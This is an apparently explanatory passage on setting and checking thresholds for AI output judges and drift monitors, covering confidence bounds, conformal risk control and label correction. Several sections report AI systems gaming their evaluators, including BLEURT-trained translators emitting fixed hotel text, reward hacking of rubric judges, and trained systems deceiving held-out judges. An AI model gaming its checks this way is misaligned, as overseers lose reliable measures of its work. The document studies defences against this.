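To check the ceiling, the company runs the measure on bad pairs from its calibration set. Suppose the measure accepts 2 of 200, an observed rate of 1%. A measure with a higher true rate could easily have done as well by luck, so the company calculates a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. This is the true rate at which the measure would have only a 5% chance of accepting 2 or fewer of the 200 pairs. The bound is about 3.1%, so the result is compatible with a true rate three times the ceiling.

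*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, applies the same principle to pass rates. An agent passes only if the lower confidence bound on its pass rate reaches the required level. For false acceptances, the upper confidence bound on their rate has to be below the ceiling.

The calculation is easiest when the measure accepts none of the bad pairs in the test. If its true rate of accepting bad pairs were 1%, it would reject all n of them with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The company needs to test more bad pairs for each error it wants to allow.

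| Bad pairs wrongly accepted | Bad pairs needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

These numbers count only bad pairs. At a base rate of 5%, the company would have to label about 6,000 real outputs to find 299 bad ones, so planted errors are very useful. But a bound from planted errors holds only for the mixture of errors that was planted. To show a rate below 1% for dropped conditions, the company needs 299 pairs with dropped conditions. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 bad pairs and no misses.

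### Stopping when the result looks good

The table is also valid only if the company chooses the number of pairs in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that an ordinary bound is no longer valid if a team watches the results and stops when they look good. Suppose the company tests 299 pairs, continues to 473 if it finds an error, and then to 628 if it still hasn't passed. A measure whose true error rate is exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each test taken alone, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one of the three.

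Some methods remain valid however often the team checks the results. One is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the false acceptance rate is below 1%. The gambler's money is multiplied by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, each time the measure rejects a bad pair, and by 0.1 each time it accepts one. If the true rate is 1%, these bets are fair, because 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, and at any higher rate they lose money on average. The chance of ever turning £1 into £20 at fair or unfavourable odds is at most 1 in 20. So if the gambler reaches £20, the company can stop and conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

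This takes 332 pairs instead of 299 if there are no false acceptances, and 587 if there is one. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a method of this kind to certify the reliability of systems made of several agents. When they tested it with different bets, it wrongly certified a system at most 4.71% of the time, below the 5% limit.

### Two judges with the same blind spots

The company might try to meet its ceiling by also requiring a second judge to accept each output. Two judges that each have a false acceptance rate of 3% would have a combined rate of 0.09%, but only if their errors were independent.

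Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption of independence in 18,000 tasks where one AI agent handed its work to another. When the same model filled both roles, both agents failed in 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. If two judges with error rates of 3% shared errors to that extent, both would err on about 2.8% of cases, so the second judge would add almost nothing.

The figure may not apply to judges, because the agents were not comparing texts and the second worked from what the first had passed on, which may have increased the overlap in their failures. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between the two agents' failures. Choosing a model from another developer did not reduce it significantly further.

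The company should run both judges on its calibration set and count the bad pairs that both accept, rather than multiply the judges' rates. It can then treat the combination as a single measure and calculate the bound as before. Without this test, it can safely assume only that the combined rate could be as high as the better judge's.

### Choosing and checking on different data

A confidence bound also fails if the company uses the same pairs to choose the measure and to test it. Suppose it tries 20 wordings of a judge's instructions on 100 bad pairs each. Every wording has an underlying false acceptance rate of 3%, so each has a 4.8% chance of making no errors. If the wordings' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 makes no errors is 62%. The company would probably pick that wording and believe it was better, but the wording would still accept about 3% of new bad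 pairs.

The same applies to cut-offs, so the company should calculate the bound only on the held-back part of the calibration set. If the chosen cut-off fails there, the company needs new pairs for another attempt. Even with new pairs each time, a team that ran the 299-pair test five times would have a 22% chance of passing at least once if the true rate of its measure was still 1% each time.

New data can also show that an effect was never there. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, looks for signs that an AI agent loses its distinctive character in long conversations. One proposed sign is the entropy of the agent's opening words, which measures how much they vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. Tanner suggests treating a value of at least about 2.5 as healthy and one below about 1.5 as an alarm. But the long conversations behind these figures repeated the same filler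 text. In a related experiment, a decline seen with repeated filler was not measurable with varied filler in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. Tanner calls the limits exploratory and says they need validation on held-out data before anyone uses them.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to choose the cut-off directly from the tolerance. For false acceptances, it works as follows:

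1. Collect n bad pairs and score them.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the bad pairs it would accept. Call this number k.
3. Choose the least strict cut-off for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the ceiling.

The added 1 counts the next bad output as one the measure accepts, which allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. The following invented example uses 200 bad pairs.

| Cut-off on the judge's score | Bad pairs accepted | Observed rate | (k + 1)/(n + 1) | 95% upper bound |
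|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 0.5% | 1.00% | 2.35% |
| 90 | 3 | 1.5% | 1.99% | 3.83% |
| 85 | 8 | 4.0% | 4.48% | 7.10% |

With a ceiling of 1%, the method gives a cut-off of 95, because 2/201 is just under 1%. With fewer than 99 bad pairs, no cut-off that accepts outputs would meet the ceiling, because even k = 0 would give more than 1%.

The last two columns differ because conformal risk control only guarantees that the rate is at most 1% on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the pairs. In some repetitions, the chosen cut-off will have a higher rate. The confidence bound is stricter because it concerns the particular cut-off the company will use. At 95, the company can't yet say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A company that sets hundreds of cut-offs for minor rules may be satisfied with the average, but for R it should want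 the bound.

The method can also account for the severity of errors. Instead of counting bad pairs, the company can give each accepted pair a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for a correct restatement. It then uses the sum of the losses in place of k and sets a ceiling on the average loss. The loss must never increase when the cut-off becomes stricter, and this holds here because rejecting an output sets its loss to 0.

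The guarantee assumes that the next case and the calibration pairs are exchangeable, as if they had all been shuffled together and the next case drawn at random. It assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed or how good the measure is. But if every planted error is an inserted "not", the guarantee doesn't cover a change from "must" to "should". It also stops holding if the company replaces the AI system or adds a different kind of rule, or if someone writes outputs to fool the judge.

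Ordinary confidence bounds have the same limitation. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore treat the conditions of a test as part of its result. Their certificates list the mixture of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of the agents, and apply only under those conditions. The company should record these details with its cut-off so that it knows when to recalibrate.

### Default cut-offs

Software for testing AI outputs often comes with a default cut-off, such as a cosine of 0.75. A default can't reflect the company's tolerance, and its effect depends on the encoder. Based on the averages measured by Parupudi and by Nikiema and colleagues, 0.75 would accept a typical random pair with RoBERTa-base and a typical negated text with all-mpnet-base-v2. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 with all-mpnet-base-v2 would still accept the typical negated text but reject the typical text with synonyms.

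A cut-off that suits the company's rules on average may not suit any single one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correct restatements of R score at least 0.84 and wrong ones up to 0.80, while correct restatements of a rule about opening hours score at least 0.95 and wrong ones up to 0.93. A cut-off of 0.82 would work for R but accept wrong opening hours, while 0.94 would work for the opening hours but reject correct restatements of R.

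Semantic caches save computation by reusing a stored answer when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one. Existing caches apply one similarity cut-off to all prompts. *vCache* (2025) instead learns a separate cut-off for each stored prompt while the cache is in use, and aims to keep the error rate below a limit that the user sets.

Each separate cut-off needs its own evidence. With 40 rules and 299 bad pairs for each, the company would need 11,960 bad pairs. As a compromise, it could have rules that behave alike share a cut-off, with one group for rules with numbers and another for rules with conditions, for example, and set individual cut-offs only for the few rules where a mistake would be serious.

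### Differences too small to matter

Companies also use thresholds to decide whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) studied how far apart two translation systems' scores must be before people notice a difference. The gap depends on the measure, so a one-point improvement doesn't mean the same thing on every measure.

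With enough outputs, even a difference in the average too small for any reader to notice becomes statistically significant, so a statistical test can't show whether the difference matters. Before switching systems because the average cosine has risen from 0.912 to 0.918, the company should have people compare the two systems' outputs and count the material differences in each.

### A noise baseline for drift

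Drift scores also need a threshold, because two samples from an unchanged system always differ. The company has to know how large the score can get by chance, and Narayanan and Nagaraj show that this calculation can easily go wrong.

Their monitor turns an agent's written reasoning into embeddings. It averages the embeddings from a validation period, averages those from the last 100 uses, and calculates a score of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two averages. One might split the validation data in half at random many times, calculate the score between the halves each time, and set the limit at the value that only 5% of the splits exceed.

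However, the halves are not the same size as the samples in the real comparison. Averages of small samples are noisier, and the typical score between two samples from an unchanged agent is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. The most important agents have 500 validation samples, so each half contains 250. The table applies the formula to the three sample sizes in the scheme.

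| Validation samples | Noise between halves | Noise in the real comparison with 100 uses | Limit from halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 | 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 | too strict |
| 200 | 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.020 | 1/200 + 1/100 = 0.015 | too lax |
| 50 | 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.080 | 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.030 | too lax |

With 500 samples, the real comparison is 1.5 times as noisy as the one between halves. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that the monitor then raised an alarm for unchanged agents about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The rate is so high because chance differences average out across the 128 coordinates of their embeddings, so the scores of unchanged agents lie close together. A typical score in the real comparison is 50% above the typical score between halves, while the limit from the halves is, by a rough calculation, only about 20% above it.

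With 50 samples, the limit is too high instead. For one such agent it was 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052, and the monitor gave only a mild warning about drift that should have triggered the strongest one.

The remedy is to set the limit by copying the real comparison. The program draws 500 samples with replacement from the validation data for one average and 100 for the other, then calculates the score. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the limit at the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. In a simulation with 17 agents, the corrected monitor flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that hadn't. This was an easy test, because the embeddings were artificial and the drift was large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real data may vary more from week to week than random resampling suggests, in which case the limit would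 again be too strict.

The 5% is the tolerated rate of false alarms, so a company that checks 20 unchanged agents every week should expect about one false alarm a week. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore use two limits. A score just above the lower limit leads to a human review, and the monitor takes an agent out of service only if the score exceeds 1.5 times that limit or the warning persists.

### The borrowed limit of 0.877

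The riskiest shortcut is to take a threshold from another publication without checking what it measured. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that runs teams of AI agents, some of which act as judges. The software compares each judge's recent scores with a reference distribution and suspends the judge if the Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds a threshold Θ of 0.877. Bhardwaj attributes this threshold to the earlier work on contracts and says it was calibrated on 18,000 agent sessions.

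In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, however, Θ is the reliability index, where a high value is good. That paper reports 1,980 sessions. Its limits on drift are θ₁ and θ₂, and Bhardwaj leaves their values to each deployment. A reliability score of 0.877 would be unremarkable, slightly below AgentAssert's threshold of 0.90, but a divergence of 0.877 would mean that almost nothing remained of the original behaviour. The most likely explanation is that the symbol, and perhaps the number too, was taken from the reliability index and applied to divergence.

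Whether the limit can ever take effect depends on the base of the logarithm. If two distributions have no outcome in common, their average is p/2 wherever one of them has a share p, so every logarithm in the formula is log 2. The divergence is then ½ log 2 + ½ log 2 = log 2, its maximum. With logarithms to base 2, as in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, the maximum is 1. With natural logarithms it is 0.693, so a limit of 0.877 would never trigger an alarm. *Qualixar OS* gives the formula without naming the base. Tanner uses the square root of the divergence with natural logarithms, so the maximum is √0.693, or 0.833.

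Even with base 2, the limit would be useless for R. Suppose the system sent records without consent in 95% of all cases and split the other 5% between lawful transfers and refusals in the expected ratio of nine to one. The divergence would be about 0.855, still below the limit.

Other symbols in these papers also change meaning. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, k is the time an agent has to recover and δ is the share of soft constraints it may violate. *AgentAssay* attributes the same notation to the contract framework but defines k as a number of consecutive observations and δ as a limit on drift. In the reliability index, E originally combined the time to recover with the severity of the violation, but the sequel defines it as a count of violations. A threshold for Θ that suits one version may therefore not suit the other.

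The company can instead work out a limit from its own records. Tanner notes that for small changes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence in natural logarithms is about one eighth of the sum of the squared changes in share, each divided by the expected share. If the system's behaviour stays at 90% and 10%, chance alone will push this divergence above 0.0005, or 0.0007 bits, in about 5% of months with 1,000 independent requests. The month with 20 breaches had a divergence of 0.010 bits, about 14 times this limit. Ordinary changes in how many customers sign would also push the divergence over such a strict limit, so the company should compare several normal months before choosing a value.

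## Keeping the measure valid in use

The company sets its cut-off for one AI system, one judge and one version of R, and any of these may change. The system may also learn to produce outputs that score well without being correct. To tell these changes apart, the company needs a frozen set of labelled pairs whose texts never change, and a regular supply of new outputs that people label.

| What changes | Scores on the frozen set | Scores on new outputs | Human labels on new outputs |
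|---|---|---|---|
| The system's outputs | same | rise or fall | usually move with the scores |
| The judge or embedding model | change | change | same |
| The company's policy, but not the text of R | same | same | more failures among accepted outputs |
| The system learns to score well | same | rise | no better, or worse |

Suppose the judge used to reject 8% of outputs and now rejects 12%. If it still gives the frozen pairs the same verdicts, the outputs have probably become worse. If those verdicts have changed, the judge may be the cause. It is harder to notice a change of policy or a system that has learned to score well, because they show up only in the human labels.

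### Ordinary variation

A system's outputs can vary somewhat even when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini (about seven different texts in 30 runs) and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B (about three). Slightly rewording the prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every answer was different.

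Nicholson compared only the wording, so these figures don't measure how often the meaning changed. The company can find out by repeating some of its own prompts and counting how often people's labels differ between the answers.

Rejection rates also vary by chance. If the judge rejects 8% of outputs on average and there are 1,000 independent outputs a month, the monthly rate will fall between about 6.3% and 9.7% in 95% of months. A rise from 8% to 9% is therefore no reason to change the cut-off.

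### New versions of the judge and the rule

If the company calls a hosted model by a general name instead of a dated version, the provider may replace the model without the company noticing. The company should use a dated version where it can, and rerun the frozen set before switching to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that practitioners' guides already recommend rerunning the same human-labelled data when the judge changes.

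The company should compare the old and new judges' verdicts pair by pair and by type of error, because judges with the same totals can make different errors. For example, each might wrongly accept 4 of 200 bad pairs, but the old judge misses four changed names and the new one misses four dropped conditions. The company should also run the old judge twice to see how many verdicts change without a new version. If it changes the embedding model, it must also recompute the vectors for the stored references, since vectors from different models aren't comparable.

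A policy change needs a different check. If the company decides that a transcribed phone call now counts as written consent, some labels in the frozen set become wrong, but the judge's scores stay the same. Someone has to compare R with current policy periodically, relabel the affected pairs and keep the old labels with their dates.

### BLEURT's universal translations

Training a system on a measure rewards bad outputs that the measure mistakenly scores highly as much as it rewards good ones. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in machine translation with BLEURT, a model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference.

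Yan and colleagues trained translation systems in the usual way, then continued training with one measure at a time. The system wrote 12 candidate translations of a sentence, the measure scored them against the reference, and training made the better-scoring candidates more likely. For English to German, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15%, but BLEU fell to almost zero, and the scores on BERTScore and COMET, another trained measure, became negative.

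The system had learned to ignore the source text. Two German passages praising a hotel's location and staff, identical except for one capital letter, made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. One such passage scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to the many hotel reviews in the training data.

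Training on BLEURT also failed for translation from English to Chinese. For translation into English, the other measures stayed stable, so a team that tested only in that direction would have missed the problem.

### LLM judges as training rewards

Developers now also train systems on the verdicts of LLM judges that compare outputs with a reference answer or a rubric. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such automatic rewards. They found that random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a system can learn to trigger may stop the system from improving or ruin it, sometimes even when they are rare at first. A low false acceptance rate on the calibration set is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

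In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a system on medical questions with a weak judge and checked the results with three stronger judges. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the rubric criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three stronger judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

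The most common error (about a third of cases) was accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions. C has the same fault. A better judge also couldn't repair gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained system, while judges without it preferred the untrained one, and factual correctness and conciseness had declined during training.

Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad but score higher than every good one. If the company generates ten restatements of R and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will keep a bad one 9.6% of the time. With 100 restatements, it will do so 63% of the time.

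### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to hold a second measure out of training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge from another model family grades the same responses every 20 training steps, and a widening gap between its scores and the training judge's is the warning sign. A judge that is always too lenient by the same amount can't widen the gap.

Held-out judges can fail too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that some trained systems scored very well by deceiving both a judge that hadn't supplied their rewards and a different judge used in a public benchmark. The first judge was not fully independent, because it had labelled the data for the training judges. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception by reading the outputs, which is a good reason for human spot checks.

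Spot checks can reveal a problem, but they may be too rare to prevent it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which a perfectly reliable checker replaced the faulty one at some training steps. When the reliable checker was used at every tenth step, progress was delayed rather than halted. Preventing the worst failures required using it at every second step, which is more often than people could realistically label outputs. Even then, the system kept producing outputs that exploited the faulty checker's error.

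Retraining the judge on outputs that it wrongly accepted has helped more. In one study in the review, retraining cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had caused. But a fresh search still found outputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. In *Gaia2* (2026), a narrower repair, an extra check on style, stopped an agent from exploiting its judge in follow-up experiments.

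Combining measures can also help. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT together with BERTScore, the repeated hotel passages disappeared. They caution that comparing measures can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. The evidence for all these remedies is still limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models.

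### Correcting a reported failure rate

Even without such pressure, the share of outputs a judge rejects is not the share that is bad. Let θ be the true share of bad outputs, s the share of bad outputs that the judge catches and c the share of good outputs that it clears. The share it rejects is then

p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × (1 − c),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose the judge rejects 8% of 10,000 outputs, and that it catches 90% of bad outputs and accepts 95% of good ones. The estimated true rate of bad outputs is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. Of the 800 rejected outputs, about 318 are bad and 482 are good. About 35 of the 9,200 accepted outputs are also bad, a rate of 0.38%, which is almost four times the company's tolerance of one in a thousand.

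Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. They also account for the fact that s and c are themselves estimates. With n new outputs and calibration sets of g good and b bad pairs, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/g + θ² × s(1 − s)/b] / (s + c − 1)².

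The estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance gives an approximate 95% interval. The three calibration sets below are invented and have the same observed error rates.

| Good pairs | Bad pairs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 3.5% | 0.0% to 7.0% |
| 360 | 40 | 3.5% | 0.9% to 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.5% | 1.9% to 5.2% |

With 200 pairs of each kind, the company can conclude little more than that the rate is below 7%. Lee and colleagues' full formula, which adjusts for small samples, gives 0% to 6.5%. Scoring a million outputs instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from c. Most outputs are good, so a small error in c changes the estimate a lot. Good pairs therefore matter most for this estimate, whereas a bound on the false acceptance rate depends on bad pairs. Lee and colleagues suggest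 labelling about ten pairs of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest between the two kinds.

### When the correction fails

The formula requires s + c to be greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than guessing. In the example, the estimate is negative if the judge rejects less than 5% of outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, but this doesn't prove that there are no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations from a working system in which the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate.

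The correction still works if bad outputs become more common, as long as s and c stay the same, but they may not. Suppose the company installs a new system that mostly makes errors like C, and the judge catches only 50% of its bad outputs. If 5% of the new system's outputs are bad, the judge rejects 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.25% of all its outputs. With the old value of s, the corrected rate is 2.6%. This is lower than the old system's 3.5%, so the new system looks better although it is worse.

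Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, one judge's s + c − 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

It is safer to label a random sample of the new system's own outputs. A method called PPI++ starts from the share of the sample that people label as bad, then adjusts it according to how much the judge's rejection rate on all outputs differs from its rate on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

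### What a system's own record can establish

The correction depends on human labels because the same rejection rate can have different causes. A rate of 8% could come from a perfect judge and a system with 8% bad outputs, or from a perfect system and a judge that rejects 8% of good outputs.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make an argument that resembles Fernandez's but covers everything in a system's record. Suppose two possible runs of a system leave the same record, but the system kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other. A monitor that uses only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that use the same record doesn't help.

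Their example is a coding agent that has to update a particular service and can reach it only through an alias. If the alias secretly points to another service and every response looks the same as it would from the right one, nobody can detect the mistake from the agent's record. Similarly, the consent register might contain the entry "agreed in writing" both for a customer who signed a form and for one whose phone call a clerk entered wrongly. To find out which happened, someone has to check for the form or ask the customer.

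The proof is sound, but it applies only where two such runs are possible, and Li and colleagues accept that this must be shown for each deployment. It does not apply to a limit of 50 transfers a day, for example, because a complete and accurate log shows whether the system complied. The result also depends on what counts as the record. Li and colleagues include everything the system can read, so giving the system access to the signed forms would remove the ambiguity, unless someone could forge a form.

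Their standard of certification is also strict, since it requires that the monitor never be wrong. A company that tolerates one failure in a thousand can accept a monitor that is occasionally fooled, but it still needs outside information to estimate how often that happens. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated a warning signal from the trained system's own probabilities. In all four of their main runs, the signal peaked within 100 training steps of when the stronger judges' scores did, but they could establish this only by comparing the two.

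Li and colleagues also argue that systems serving human purposes need human judgement. Their proof doesn't establish this, because an authenticated database could supply the missing information. The claim depends on a separate premise, that only people or institutions may set the goals of such systems.

### A schedule of checks

The intervals and sample sizes below are examples.

| When | What the company does |
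|---|---|
| At the start | Records the versions of the system, judge, instructions and R, and sets aside the frozen set |
| Before any change to the judge or its instructions | Runs the frozen set with the old and new versions |
| Every week | Compares the rejection rate with its ordinary variation |
| Every month | Has people label 100 rejected and 300 accepted outputs, chosen at random |
| Every three months | Compares R with current policy and scores a sample with a second judge |

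As with the held-back pairs, nobody should use the frozen set to train the system or to reword the judge's instructions. Examples of new kinds of error should go into a separate set, so that results on the frozen set remain comparable over time.

The monthly sample has to include accepted outputs, because the bad outputs that the judge missed are among them. Suppose people find 40 bad outputs in a sample of 100 rejected ones and 1 in a sample of 300 accepted ones. If the judge rejected 800 outputs and accepted 9,200 in all, the estimated total is 320 + 31 = 351 bad outputs, or 3.5%. Dividing 41 by 400 would give 10%, which is too high because rejected outputs are overrepresented in the sample. By this estimate, the judge caught 320 of the 351 bad outputs, or 91%. But finding one bad output in 300 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.6% among accepted outputs, in which case the judge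 caught only about 69%.

The company should decide in advance when to reset the cut-off. It should do so whenever the judge, its instructions or R changes, and whenever two or more of the month's 300 accepted outputs are bad. If the true rate of bad outputs is the tolerated 0.1%, two or more will appear by chance in about 4% of months. If the rate has risen to 1%, this will happen in 80% of months. A rate of 0.38% would produce this result in only about a third of months, so the company should also add up the results over six months and check for five or more bad outputs among the 1,800. At that rate, it would find them about 81% of the time.

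The right response depends on the cause. If the judge has changed, the company has to choose a new cut-off and test it on held-back pairs. If bad outputs have become more common but the judge is as accurate as before, the company can repair the system or make the cut-off stricter. If the system has learned to exploit the judge, a stricter cut-off may do harm, because the outputs that exploit it can have the highest scores. The company then needs a different measure and should return to a version of the system from before the scores and the human labels diverged.
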